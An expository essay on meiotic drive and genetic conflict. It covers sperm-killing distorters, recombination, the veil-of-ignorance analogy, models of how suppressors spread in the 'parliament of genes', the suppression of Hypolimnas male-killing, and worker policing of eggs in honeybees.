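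The t-haplotype of house mice comes close to a toxin and an antidote. At least four of its genes act before the developing sperm separate, so their products can affect all the sperm. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* describes how these products disrupt a protein that regulates how the sperm's tail beats. Sperm with the t-haplotype also make a resistant form of that protein, which stays in the cell that made it and partly restores normal swimming. A carrier's semen contains equal numbers of sperm with and without the t-haplotype, according to *Bypassing Mendel’s First Law*, but the others swim vigorously without making progress, so nearly all his offspring inherit the t-haplotype.

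The rescue is incomplete. Carriers father few offspring when their sperm compete with an ordinary male's, and *Meiotic drive changes sperm precedence patterns in house mice* takes this as a sign that even sperm with the t-haplotype are impaired. Female carriers pass the t-haplotype to only half of their offspring. A distorter that biases transmission in one sex but harms both equally must meet a stricter condition, 2*c* < *t*(1 − *c*). With a *t* of 0.8, it could reduce its carriers' offspring by at most 29 per cent, compared with 44 per cent if it biased transmission in both sexes.

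In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some X chromosomes destroy sperm that carry a Y. Normally, half of a male's sperm carry his X and produce daughters, and the other half carry his Y and produce sons. Males with the distorting X have only daughters, so *t* is 1. Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019), in *Ancient gene drives*, report that these males make fewer sperm but still enough to keep females highly fertile, so the distorting X gets into more offspring than a normal X would. It reaches a frequency of about 30 per cent near the border between the United States and Mexico. In experiments it has spread so far that populations died out because of their skewed sex ratio. Selection on the X doesn't prevent this, because an X that produces only daughters leaves more copies than other X chromosomes as long as there are males to carry it.

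SD and the t-haplotype both act on sperm after meiosis has divided the alleles equally among them. A restriction on chromosome division alone would therefore still let a gene increase its own chance of being passed on. For two alleles to share a goal, they must have an equal chance of being in the sperm that fertilizes the egg.

Even a distorter such as SD conflicts with the other genes only over which chromosome gets into the offspring. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* observes that SD gains by disrupting rival sperm, not by changing some trait of the fly. Any other harm SD does to the fly, such as making it fly or feed badly, also reduces the number of SD's own copies, so selection on SD opposes that harm, as selection on the other genes does.

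### How recombination breaks up a distorter's alliances

SD and the t-haplotype each need at least two pieces of DNA, one to damage sperm and another to protect the sperm that inherit it. Recombination, the reshuffling of genes by crossing over, can separate the two.

Suppose that one of a male's chromosomes carries a killer gene and a resistance gene, and the other carries neither. The killer destroys every sperm that lacks resistance. If the two genes always stay together, every surviving sperm carries the killer. Now let crossing over separate them in a fraction *s* of the sperm. Half of these have the killer without resistance and die, and the other half have resistance without the killer and survive. Among all the survivors, the killer is then in a fraction 1 − *s*. Setting this equal to (1 + *t*)/2 gives

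*t* = 1 − 2*s*.

If crossing over separates the genes in a tenth of the sperm, the killer still reaches 90 per cent of the offspring. Genes on different chromosomes separate in half of the sperm, so *t* is zero and the killer gains nothing, however many sperm it destroys. The resistance gene is in every surviving sperm, and as it spreads without the killer, fewer and fewer sperm remain that the killer can destroy.

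*The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* calls a killer joined to a sensitive target a "suicide" combination and concludes that a two-part distorter can't invade a population if its parts segregate independently. Other genes can also gain by staying close to a distorter. Navarro-Dominguez, Chang and colleagues (2022) note in *Epistatic selection on a selfish Segregation Distorter supergene* that linked genes can strengthen the bias, which creates selection to suppress recombination among them.

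Recombination can be suppressed by an inversion, a stretch of chromosome that lies the wrong way round and so rarely exchanges genes successfully with a normal partner. Five inversions hold the t-haplotype together. The distorting X of *D. pseudoobscura* has a set of inversions more than a million years old, containing over 2,100 genes, and SD chromosomes often have inversions too. X and Y chromosomes differ so much that they generally don't recombine with each other. In *Drosophila* species, biologists have found more than 20 distorters on sex chromosomes and only one elsewhere. Part of that difference arises because distorters on sex chromosomes are easier to notice, since they can produce families of daughters.

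Blocking recombination has a drawback for the distorter. Selection is worse at removing harmful mutations from a region that can't recombine, so they build up there and raise *c*. *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation Distorter Chromosomes in African Populations* lists these mutations among the reasons why SD stays rare, at a frequency of 1 to 5 per cent, along with low sperm counts, the sterility of many males with two copies of SD, and genes that suppress it.

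Crossing over may also protect against a gene that attacks the neighbouring cell after the last division of meiosis. Haig explains in *Games in Tetrads* (2010) that two alleles sometimes separate at the first division and sometimes at the second, depending on where their chromosomes crossed over. The neighbouring cell may therefore carry either the rival allele or another copy of the attacker, so a gene that always attacked would often destroy a copy of itself.

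However, recombination doesn't protect against a distorter that consists of a single gene. Each Spok gene of the fungus *Podospora* produces both a toxin that spreads to all the spores and an antidote that stays in the spores that carry the gene, so crossing over between genes can't separate the two functions.

### The veil of ignorance

In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi described a similar way of making self-interested parties impartial. An observer chooses between societies, knowing that he has an equal chance of becoming any member of the one he picks. If he maximizes his expected welfare, he will choose the society with the highest average welfare. The philosopher John Rawls used the same device, which he called the veil of ignorance, but thought that people behind it would choose the society whose worst-off members do best.

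Okasha argues that fair meiosis puts genes behind a veil of this kind, and that this gives them Harsanyi's ranking. Suppose an organism with alleles *A* and *a* has two offspring. In one outcome, one inherits *A* and the other *a*; in a second outcome, both inherit *a*. An observer with an equal chance of being either allele would value the first at ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 and the second at ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. Behind the veil, the outcomes are indistinguishable, because only the number of offspring is foreseeable, and under fair meiosis the expected number of copies of *A* is one either way. Okasha proves that the two methods agree for any number of offspring, since both give half that number.

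He also argues that Harsanyi's reasoning works better for genes than for people. Amartya Sen and John Weymark had objected that it relies on comparing welfare between people and on assuming that a gamble is worth the average of its possible results, and that Harsanyi had justified neither. Copies of genes are easy to compare because they can be counted. Selection also favours the gene with the higher expected number of copies, as long as the population is large and one organism's luck is independent of another's. Meiosis meets the second condition, since the alleles in one mouse's sperm don't depend on those in another's. A gamble on the weather would fail it, because the weather affects many organisms at once.

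The biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann extend the idea beyond meiosis in *The veil of ignorance can favour biological cooperation* (2013), distinguishing ignorance of one's role or payoff from ignorance of relatedness. *Ignorance is sometimes bliss* (2013), from Washington University in St. Louis, gives the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* as an example of ignorance about payoffs. Its cells gather into a stalk topped with spores. The stalk cells die, but when the cells gather, they may be unable to tell which of them will end up in the stalk. Honeybee workers that treat full sisters and half-sisters alike are an example of ignorance about relatedness.

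A veil of ignorance about relatedness doesn't reliably increase cooperation, though. *Does kin discrimination promote cooperation?* (Faria and Gardner, 2020) models a population in which half of all groups have a relatedness of 0.2 and half have 0.8. When selfish members gain only a modest advantage over their group mates, those that can't tell which kind of group they are in evolve a cooperation level of 0.67, compared with an average of 0.61 for those that can. When the advantage is greater, those that can't tell cooperate less, at 0.33 compared with 0.39. The case for fair meiosis survives this result, because each allele's expected share is half of the offspring no matter how cooperation varies with relatedness.

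Biologists and philosophers also disagree about which part of meiosis is the veil. In *Mendel's Demon* (2000), the biologist Mark Ridley locates it mainly in recombination, which makes it unpredictable which other genes will accompany a given gene. Okasha replies that Harsanyi's observer doesn't know who he himself will become, and that nothing in Harsanyi's argument corresponds to ignorance about one's companions. Okasha is right about the analogy. Recombination helps to explain how meiosis stays fair, but the alleles agree under fair meiosis because each has an equal chance of getting into a sperm.

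The analogy doesn't explain every feature of meiosis. An organism could toss one coin for all of its sperm, giving them all *A* or all *a*. Each allele's expected share of the copies would still be half, and the two alleles' interests would still align. Okasha says he doesn't know why evolution produced a separate toss for each sperm.

The veil also doesn't make genes impartial in the way Harsanyi's observer is. The observer gives weight to everyone's welfare because he might be any of them, but *A* can't turn into *a*, and copies of *a* never count towards its success. *A* promotes them only because it can't promote its own copies separately. For the same reason, agreement behind a veil needn't be just. Queller gives the example of ants that steal pupae from other colonies. The captives take on the odour of the nest where they emerge and work for it as if it were their own.

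A gene may be able to cheat even without any information about which sperm will inherit it, provided that what later happens to a sperm depends on the genes it carries. When the damaging genes of the t-haplotype act, the developing sperm have not yet separated, and nothing determines in advance which of them will carry the t-haplotype. The t-haplotype still gains an advantage, because the damage can reach all the sperm while the protection stays with those that inherit it.

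## Checking what holds the genetic restriction in place

Some genes would gain by breaking fair meiosis, so it will last only if something keeps removing or neutralizing the mutations that break it, called distorters. Recombination helps, but it can't stop a distorter that is a single gene or is protected by an inversion. The rest of the genome is the other likely safeguard.

### The parliament of genes

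The biologist Egbert Leigh argued for this safeguard in his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*. When a distorter harms its carrier, most of the carrier's other genes leave fewer copies, so a mutation in any of them that switches the distorter off can spread. Because there are so many of these genes, Leigh expected them to suppress the distorter, and he compared the genome to a parliament.

But a distorter can also benefit other genes. When an X chromosome makes a male father only daughters, every gene on that X gains. Leigh called such a group of genes a "cabal" and the rest of the genome the "commonwealth". In *How does selection reconcile individual advantage with the good of the group?* (1977), he argued that selection within a population can produce "honest meioses" that resist distortion.

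One suppressor may be enough to switch a distorter off. A majority of genes helps only because each gene in it is another place where a suppressor might arise by mutation.

In *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, Thomas Scott and Stuart West turned Leigh's argument into a model. They had started with the narrower question of why theories that assume organisms maximize their fitness predict sex ratios very well, even though biologists have found many genes that distort them.

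### When a suppressor spreads

The model begins with an organism whose traits are all at their best values for it. A distorter pushes one trait away from its best value, which harms the organism but gets the distorter into more of the organism's offspring. This excludes Segregation Distorter, which doesn't work by changing a trait. As before, *t* is the bias in transmission and *c* is the fraction of its offspring that the carrier loses.

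Suppose *t* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.2. The distorter spreads, because *c* is less than *t*(1 − *c*), which is 0.64. Without a suppressor, it takes over the population and leaves every organism with a fifth fewer offspring.

Now suppose a suppressor arises on another chromosome. One copy switches the distorter off completely but reduces the organism's offspring by 2 per cent. The suppressor is active only in organisms that carry the distorter, so the others lose no offspring to it. The table shows the results for an organism that would otherwise have 10 offspring and has at most one copy of the distorter.

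| Number of offspring | No distorter | Distorter, no suppressor | Distorter and suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| In total | 10 | 8 | 9.8 |
| With the distorter (or the ordinary allele in its place) | 5 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| With the rival allele | 5 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| With a given allele on another chromosome | 5 | 4 | 4.9 |

The suppressor is an allele on a different chromosome from the distorter, so 4.9 offspring inherit it, while only 4 would inherit an allele that left the distorter alone. A gene right beside the distorter belongs to the cabal because the two are inherited together. If that gene suppressed the distorter, 4.9 offspring would inherit it instead of 7.2.

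A suppressor can spread through a population full of distorters if it reduces the organism's number of offspring by less than the distorter does, or *c*<sub>sup</sub> < *c*. Because the suppressor goes through fair meiosis, its spread depends only on how many offspring its carriers have. In the example, its carriers have 9.8 offspring for every 8 that other organisms have, so while the suppressor is rare, it becomes 22.5 per cent more common each generation.

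Once the suppressor is common, selection acts against the distorter, because a suppressed distorter reaches 4.9 offspring, while an ordinary allele in an organism without a distorter reaches 5. As long as some ordinary alleles remain, they replace the distorter and the trait returns to its original value. The suppressor then has no effect, so selection no longer maintains it, and a later distorter of the same kind might go unsuppressed.

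Scott and West found that suppressors that are active all the time spread to the whole population, and that the distorter can then persist without any effect. Biologists can reveal such a distorter by crossing its carriers with a population that lacks the suppressor.

### Why the distorters that persist tend to be weak

A suppressor can't spread if it reduces its carrier's number of offspring by more than the distorter does. Suppose that a distorter's harm is always a quarter of its bias, *t*, as in the example above. A suppressor that reduces offspring by 2 per cent could then spread only against distorters with a *t* above 0.08. A distorter with a *t* of 0.04 would get into 52 per cent of its carrier's offspring and reduce their number by 1 per cent. It could spread through the whole population unopposed, but the organisms would have almost as many offspring as before.

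How much distortion can survive therefore depends on how much suppressing it lowers the organism's fitness. Scott and West expect this reduction to be small, because cells can often silence a gene before they make its protein.

Suppressors also spread faster against strong distorters. If a distorter reduces fitness by 20 per cent, a rare suppressor becomes a hundred times as common in about 23 generations. If the reduction is 3 per cent, the suppressor's advantage is only about 1 per cent per generation, and the same increase takes about 450 generations.

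A weak distorter may not stay weak. Suppose the one with a *t* of 0.04 has spread to every organism, and a mutation raises its *t* to 0.12 and the harm it does to the organism from 1 to 3 per cent. In competition with the weaker version, the mutant gains 0.08 in transmission and does an extra 0.02 of harm. According to Scott and West, it spreads if the extra transmission, multiplied by the fraction of offspring that survive the harm, exceeds the extra harm. Here 0.08 × 0.97 is about 0.078, well above 0.02, so the stronger version takes over. But it now does more harm than suppression does, so a suppressor can spread too. Scott and West assume that the two versions are similar enough for one suppressor to silence both, in which case the population loses both.

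If *k* is the amount by which the distorter changes the trait, selection increases *k* in small steps until

(d*t*/d*k*)(1 − *c*) = d*c*/d*k*.

At this point, the distorter gains as much from slightly more transmission as it loses from slightly more harm. It avoids suppression only if it does less harm at this point than suppression would. Otherwise, selection for a stronger distorter leads to its removal.

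Scott and West found the same pattern in models of three quite different distorters. The first was an X chromosome that kills sperm carrying a Y. The second was a gene that makes its carrier help others, but is active only when inherited from the mother. The third was a bacterial gene that makes a substance that benefits neighbouring cells. This gene sits on a plasmid, a piece of DNA that can move between cells.

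In the sex-ratio model, distortion remains substantial only if suppression greatly reduces a male's number of offspring and the distorter would otherwise evolve to be strong. A rough calculation shows how large the reduction would have to be. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so when females outnumber males, the average male has more offspring than the average female. If 60 per cent of a population is female, a son has on average 1.5 times as many offspring as a daughter. Counting each daughter as 1 and each son as 1.5, a male with the distorter who fathers 6 daughters and 4 sons scores 6 + 4 × 1.5 = 12. If a suppressor gives him 5 of each, he scores 12.5. The suppressor therefore spreads only if it reduces his number of offspring by less than 4 per cent.

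If 80 per cent of the population is female, a son is worth 4 daughters. Out of 10 offspring, a male with the distorter has 8 daughters and 2 sons, worth 8 + 2 × 4 = 16 daughters. With the distorter suppressed, he has 5 of each, worth 25. The suppressor could therefore reduce his fitness by up to 36 per cent and still spread. The real limit is higher, because the calculation ignores the sperm that the distorter destroys. A strongly biased sex ratio therefore shouldn't last merely because suppression reduces fitness, unless the reduction is very large.

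### How long a suppressor takes to arise

The calculations so far assume that a suppressor is available. Scott and West relax this assumption in a second set of models, where new distorters and suppressors keep arising by mutation. A cabal makes up a fraction *θ* of the genome, and the commonwealth makes up the other 1 − *θ*. If every gene is equally likely to produce a distorter or suppressor for its own side, a small cabal rarely produces distorters, and the large commonwealth soon produces suppressors for them.

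Let ρ<sub>D</sub> be the chance per generation that a gene in the cabal becomes a distorter, and ρ<sub>S</sub> the chance that a gene in the commonwealth becomes a suppressor of it. If distorters and suppressors spread quickly once they exist, a distorter is active for a fraction of the time equal to the wait for a suppressor divided by the time between distorters, or

*θ*ρ<sub>D</sub>/[(1 − *θ*)ρ<sub>S</sub>].

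Multiplying this by the strength of the distorter gives the average distortion of the trait. Genome size cancels out because a larger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion.

Scott and West estimate *θ* for several real cabals. The table uses their estimates to show how much of the time a distorter would be active, first if suppressors arise as readily as distorters and then if they arise a tenth as readily.

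| Cabal | *θ* | Time active, equal rates | Time active, suppressors a tenth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y chromosome of *Drosophila melanogaster* | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Plasmids of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* | 0.036 | 3.7% | 37% |
| X chromosomes and genes outside the nucleus in women | 0.04 | 4.2% | 42% |

A small cabal therefore has little influence if suppressors arise about as readily as distorters. If suppressors arise much less readily, even a cabal of 4 per cent could distort a trait much of the time. The formula no longer applies when cabals are so large that several distorters are active at once. Distortion is then worse than the formula predicts if each distorter needs its own suppressor, and milder if a suppressor of one distorter also partly works against others.

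A low average can also hide long periods of distortion. In one of Scott and West's examples, the genome has a million genes, and each has a one in 100 billion chance per generation of producing a distorter or suppressor. If the cabal is 4 per cent of the genome, a new distorter appears every 2.5 million generations and goes unsuppressed for about 100,000. A biologist who studied the species during that time would see no sign that the parliament suppresses distorters.

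### A butterfly that waited a thousand generations

The butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina* shows how fast a suppressor can spread and how long one can take to appear. Many of these butterflies carry *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside their cells and passes only from mothers to offspring. In some populations it kills male embryos, which could not have passed it on. The butterfly's own genes lose half of the brood, the more valuable half when males are rare.

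In Southeast Asia, infected females have as many sons as daughters. Hornett, Charlat and colleagues (2006), in *Evolution of Male-Killer Suppression in a Natural Population*, traced this to the butterflies' genes. The same bacterium stopped killing males when its host had a Southeast Asian father, and the pattern over several generations fitted a single suppressor that needs only one copy to work. In simulations where 80 to 90 per cent of females were infected, as they had been in Borneo, such a suppressor took 48 to 55 generations to rise in frequency from 1 to 95 per cent.

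On the islands of Independent Samoa, biologists saw a suppressor spread. In 2001 there were about 100 females for every male. A butterfly carrying the suppressor then arrived from elsewhere, and the sex ratio returned to one to one between 2004 and 2006. With ten generations a year, those two years amount to about 20 generations. (Scott and West put the fastest spread at about five generations and cite Hornett and colleagues, whose simulations took roughly five years.)

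The wait for suppression to evolve had been far longer. According to *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina* (Reynolds, Hornett and colleagues, 2019), Samoa's extreme sex ratio had lasted for at least 100 years, and in Borneo more than 90 per cent of females were infected for over 80 years before suppression spread in the 1970s. That makes 800 to 1,000 generations without a response, though selection was stronger than it was when resistance to the insecticide DDT evolved within ten years. Tahiti still had no suppression at the time of the paper.

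Severe harm to the suppressor's carriers can't explain the delay. Earlier modelling had shown that where nearly all females carry the male-killer, even a suppressor that kills females can begin to spread, because the males it rescues have so many mates.

Reynolds and colleagues tested another explanation, that suppression requires mutations in several parts of the genome. They followed markers on all 31 chromosomes through a family in which only sons with the suppressor could survive. Only the marker on chromosome 25 was present in every surviving son, so a single region seems to be enough. The sample was small, with seven sons for most chromosomes, but no other marker from the suppressor's population appeared in more than five of them. Suppression requires either several changes in the region on chromosome 25 or one very unusual mutation there. In other butterflies and moths, this region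 contains *doublesex*, a gene that helps determine sex, and perhaps few mutations can alter such a gene without serious damage.

The delay fits Scott and West's second set of models, where waits can be even longer, but not the simpler assumption that a suppressor will soon be available. The suppressor in Samoa arrived from another population, so the majority there didn't produce its own.

### Suppressors that arise more easily

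In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a distorter gene on the X chromosome called *Dox* reduces the number of sons by disrupting sperm that carry a Y. Tao, Masly and colleagues (2007), in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I*, identified its suppressor, *Nmy*, and found that it began as a copy of part of *Dox*. A fly's cell had copied RNA made from *Dox* back into DNA and inserted that DNA into another chromosome.

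The copy later gained a second, reversed version of one stretch, so the RNA made from it can fold back on itself. Tao and colleagues predicted that the cell cuts this folded RNA into small pieces that match *Dox* and cause the cell to silence it. A version of *Nmy* that lost one of the two matching stretches no longer works. Later research confirmed that *Nmy* destroys the messages the cell would use to make the *Dox* protein, and this probably burdens the fly very little.

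*D. simulans* has at least two other independent systems of this kind. One of them, the Paris driver, has spread out of southeast Africa over the past few decades. Price and colleagues describe how it created populations with a large excess of females, and how suppressors on the Y and other chromosomes followed within years and restored the sex ratio. As Scott and West's model predicts, natural populations with stronger distorters also have stronger suppression, and the Paris driver has become rarer in some populations where it is completely suppressed.

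*Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (2025) also suggests that suppressors can be common. Segregation Distorter (SD) is a sperm-killing system in *D. melanogaster*. The paper reports on crosses between 90 strains from North Carolina and flies with an SD chromosome that normally reaches all of a male's offspring. More than half of the strains carried suppressors, which were on several chromosomes. Males with SD and one strong suppressor had 225 offspring on average, compared with 104 for males with SD alone.

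Leigh's argument applies to SD even though Scott and West's model doesn't cover it. The lost sperm reduce the male's fertility, and a suppressor gains by restoring it. But the study doesn't show that SD caused all of these suppressors to spread. They are also common in Texas populations without SD, and damage to any of many genes can weaken SD, so some may have been present for other reasons.

### Distorters that remain unsuppressed

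Other distorters have lasted far longer than the one in *Hypolimnas*. The distorting X of *Drosophila pseudoobscura* is more than a million years old, and its carriers still father only daughters. Price and colleagues know of no suppressor for it, and none for the t-haplotype of mice. They consider five explanations for such cases:

- suppressors exist but biologists have missed them
- the distorter does too little harm for suppression to pay
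- something about the species makes suppression difficult
- the right mutation hasn't happened yet
- the distorter has become nearly impossible to suppress

Biologists have looked for suppressors in large surveys of *D. pseudoobscura* since the 1940s, so they have probably not missed a common one. Nor can the absence of a common suppressor be explained by moderate harm to the males that carry it. Where 30 per cent of males carry the distorting X and all males father equally many offspring, 65 per cent of the young are female and a son is worth about 1.9 daughters. A male with the distorting X and ten daughters scores 10, while one who also has a suppressor, and so has five daughters and five sons, would score about 14.3. A suppressor could therefore reduce his number of offspring by almost 30 per cent and still spread.

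The species can evolve suppression, since a subspecies in Colombia has completely suppressed a younger distorter of its own. It also seems unlikely that the mutation has failed to appear through bad luck, because populations number hundreds of thousands of flies, breed several generations a year and have had a million years to produce it.

Price and colleagues lean towards the last explanation. An arms race, in which suppressors select for distorters that can get around them, may have made the distorter steadily more complex. Its inversions hold many genes together, so it could have collected many defences against suppressors that have since disappeared. But they acknowledge that such defences should decay once the suppressors are gone, or lose out to versions of the distorter that lack them. Until biologists identify the genes responsible, they can't tell whether a suppressor would need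 one change or many.

Something else must keep this X from taking over. *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis* (2025) lists suppressors and reduced fitness in carriers among the known limits on the spread of distorters. In *D. pseudoobscura*, one candidate is that females mate with several males, so a carrier's smaller supply of sperm has to compete with sperm from other males. This can limit how common the distorter becomes, but it doesn't restore fair meiosis in the males that carry it.

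Known cases are a poor guide to how often suppression fails, because a distorter is easiest to notice while it is still active. Hornett and colleagues suggest that the male-killers we see may be those that no host has suppressed yet. *Prophage-encoded Hm-oscar gene recapitulates Wolbachia-induced male-killing in the tea tortrix moth* (2025) describes a male-killer that was probably suppressed in another moth, *Ephestia cautella*. Biologists recorded male-killing in this moth around the 1970s, but its *Wolbachia* did not kill males in moths collected around 2000, so anyone who first studied it then would have had no reason to suspect a conflict. The bacterium still killed males after researchers moved it into a related species, which suggests that *E. cautella* had evolved a suppressor.

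The unsuppressed cases don't refute Leigh's claim that most genes would gain by suppressing a harmful distorter. In *D. pseudoobscura* that gain appears to be large, but it doesn't cause the necessary mutation to arise. Scott and West assign a rate at which suppressors arise, but the true rate may vary enormously between distorters. A biologist studying a particular genome therefore has to establish that suppressors of its distorters can arise, and can't infer this from how many of its genes would benefit.

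## Worked case: honeybee workers that destroy each other's eggs

A honeybee worker that eats another worker's egg may gain even if her colony rears no more young than before. This differs from the case of a gene that suppresses a distorter, which gains because the organism the two share has more young. The worker's gain depends on how closely she is related to the males the colony rears, which depends on the unusual way bees determine sex.

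### How an unmated worker can have sons

In honeybees, as in other bees, wasps and ants, fertilized eggs develop into females and unfertilized eggs into males. A female therefore has two copies of each gene, one from each parent, while a male has one copy, from his mother. According to Ratnieks and Visscher's *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), a honeybee queen mates with 10 to 20 males. She stores their sperm and uses it to fertilize the eggs that will become workers or new queens, leaving the others unfertilized.

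Workers are females that can't mate, but they have ovaries. *Differences between queen- and worker-laid male eggs of the honey bee* (Wegener et al., 2009) reports that a worker has 1 to 20 egg-producing tubes, compared with 130 to 200 in a queen. Because a worker has no sperm, her eggs normally develop into males. If a colony loses its queen and can't replace her, many workers start to lay, and they can produce several thousand males before the colony dies out for lack of young workers.

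### Which males a worker should favour

We can compare the males a colony could rear by how likely each is to have inherited a particular gene copy that a worker carries.

- Her own son has it with probability 1/2, because she passes on one of her two copies.
- Her brother, a son of the queen, has it with probability 1/4. Half the time the worker's copy came from the queen, and half the time the queen passed that same copy to him.
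- A full sister's son has it with probability 3/8. Their father had only one copy of each gene, so if the worker's copy came from him, her full sister has it too. If it came from the queen, the sister has it half the time. Overall the sister has it with probability 3/4, and she passes it to half of her sons.
- A half-sister's son has it with probability 1/8. A half-sister shares only copies from the queen, so she has it with probability 1/4 and passes it to half of her sons.

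In his lecture slides *Male Production*, Ratnieks also gives these figures doubled, so that a son counts as 1, but their order is the same.

Suppose the queen has mated with *k* males and each has fathered an equal share of the workers. Then 1/*k* of a worker's nestmates are her full sisters and the rest are half-sisters, so her average relatedness to their sons is

(1/*k*)(3/8) + (1 − 1/*k*)(1/8) = 1/8 + 1/(4*k*).

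| Number of fathers (*k*) | Worker's own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A worker does best with her own sons, however many males the queen has mated with. If she can't have any, she does better with other workers' sons than with brothers when the queen has mated with one male, and better with brothers when the queen has mated with more than two.

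If some fathers have many more daughters than others, biologists replace *k* with an effective number, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If three fathers sired 80, 10 and 10 per cent of the workers, the effective number is 1/(0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5. Workers in that colony would favour one another's sons over the queen's, even though she had mated three times.

A worker that knew which eggs her full sisters had laid would do better to spare them, since she is more closely related to a full sister's son (0.375) than to a brother (0.25). But honeybee workers treat full sisters and half-sisters alike, so what selection favours depends on a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons.

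Suppose a colony with ten fathers rears 100 males. If all of them are the queen's sons, they are worth 100 × 0.25 = 25 to each worker. If they are all the sons of other workers, they are worth only 15. A worker that replaces one of the queen's sons with her own raises her total from 25 to 25.25. Each worker gains by laying, but nearly all of them lose if many do, much as in the game of A and B.

A worker also gains an average of 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 by eating another worker's egg if one of the queen's eggs replaces it. The colony still rears 100 males, so the worker gains even though the colony does no better. In Frank's models, by contrast, a member gains from policing only because its group does better.

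Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of worker policing*, trace the idea to a 1984 paper by Starr. Woyciechowski and Łomnicki (1987) and Ratnieks (1988) each derived the threshold of two fathers from population genetics. Ratnieks also found that the result could change if policing raised or lowered the colony's output.

The queen has her own reason to oppose workers' eggs, since she is related to her sons by 0.5 and to her workers' sons by 0.25. In small colonies, such as those of bumblebees, she can eat the eggs herself or attack the workers that lay them. Ratnieks argues that one queen couldn't do this among up to 50,000 honeybee workers. Policing by workers doesn't have this limit, because the number of potential police grows with the number of potential layers.

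### The egg-removal experiment

Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether honeybee workers treat the two kinds of egg differently.

1. They collected queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one.
2. Using forceps, they moved both kinds into neighbouring drone cells, the cells in which bees rear males.
3. They placed the comb between frames of brood in another colony, above a mesh that kept that colony's queen away, and checked at intervals which eggs remained.

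All 15 colonies tested selectively removed worker-laid eggs. After an hour, many of the worker-laid eggs were gone, but the queen-laid eggs were still there. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, infers from the experiment that fewer than one worker-laid egg in 100 would develop.

*Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (Kärcher and Ratnieks, 2014) reports that workers in earlier experiments killed about 98 per cent of worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen-laid ones. Mistakes on that scale could make policing very harmful to the colony. However, the experimenters had moved those eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies.

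Kärcher and Ratnieks therefore followed queen-laid eggs that nobody had moved. Over two of the three days that an egg takes to hatch, workers removed only 9.6 per cent of the eggs in drone cells. The queen refilled 85 per cent of the emptied cells within three days, so only about 1.4 per cent of the drone cells were left empty. A worker is also as closely related to the replacement brother as to the one removed, so removing a queen's egg by mistake mainly causes a delay and makes the queen lay another egg.

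### How many eggs workers lay, and how many survive

To find out how many adult males are workers' sons, Visscher used a recessive gene that makes bees pale. He set up colonies in which the queen had two copies of the pale version and had mated only with males that had the normal one. All her sons were pale. Her daughters had one copy of each version, so half of their sons had the normal colour, which distinguished them from the queen's sons. From thousands of males, Visscher estimated that about one in 1,000 was a worker's son.

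Workers lay many more male eggs than this. In his 1996 study, Visscher identified the mothers of nearly 2,000 eggs by testing for an enzyme, because a newly laid egg contains only its mother's form of it. He chose colonies in which most workers had a form that the queen lacked. Of the eggs he collected within two hours, 8 out of 413 could not have come from the queen, compared with 4 out of 1,549 eggs left overnight.

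Visscher then allowed for the eggs that workers had already eaten. When he put worker-laid eggs into two of the colonies, other workers removed about 2.6 per cent of the remaining eggs every minute, so half were gone in less than half an hour. He concluded that workers lay about 7 per cent of male eggs, although anything from 4 to 14 per cent would fit his data. He also estimated that about one worker in 10,000 lays eggs, or three or four workers in a colony of the size he studied.

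If workers lay 7 per cent of the male eggs but produce only 0.1 per cent of the adult males, a worker-laid egg has little more than a hundredth of a queen-laid egg's chance of becoming an adult. Policing makes laying almost worthless, but some workers still lay and others still have to eat the eggs. The restriction also ends when the eggs hatch, because workers don't distinguish between the two kinds of male larvae.

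### Whether policing only removes bad eggs

Workers might be clearing away eggs that would not have hatched. In 2004 Pirk and colleagues put combs of eggs into mesh pockets inside strong colonies, where workers couldn't reach them. Only 22.8 per cent of the worker-laid eggs hatched, against 81.0 per cent of the queen-laid ones. But Ratnieks and Visscher had found no difference in 1989, and another team found in 2005 that queen-laid eggs hatched slightly less often.

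Wegener and colleagues suspected that these results differed because the teams had kept the eggs at different humidities. They incubated 1,080 eggs at 30, 75 and 99 per cent humidity. Among eggs left in the comb, worker-laid ones hatched less often than queen-laid ones at 30 per cent, but about as often at the two higher levels. Ratnieks and Visscher had used nearly saturated air, which would have hidden the weakness of worker-laid eggs.

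Humidity at the centre of a brood nest is usually about 40 per cent, low enough to harm worker-laid eggs. But drone cells tend to be at the edge of the nest, where the air is slightly moister, and workers sometimes leave drops of water on the cell walls. A study that used a method like Pirk's found that 60 per cent of worker-laid eggs hatched. Wegener and colleagues therefore consider it too early to say whether worker-laid and queen-laid eggs differ in viability in a normal hive.

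The hatching rates Pirk reported can't alone explain why workers' sons are so rare. If workers laid 7 per cent of the eggs and none were eaten, those rates would make workers' sons about 2 per cent of the larvae, 20 times the share that Visscher found among adults. Workers also don't seem to be looking for dead eggs. When researchers killed queen-laid eggs with carbon dioxide and gave them to colonies, the workers treated them differently from worker-laid eggs.

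The low viability of worker-laid eggs could still have helped policing to evolve. When the workers in a colony all have the same father, a worker's relatedness is 0.375 to another worker's son and 0.25 to a brother. But if Pirk's hatching rates applied, relatedness multiplied by hatching rate would be 0.375 × 0.228 = 0.09 for a worker-laid egg and 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.20 for a queen-laid egg. Selection could then favour eating worker-laid eggs even where relatedness alone would favour sparing them.

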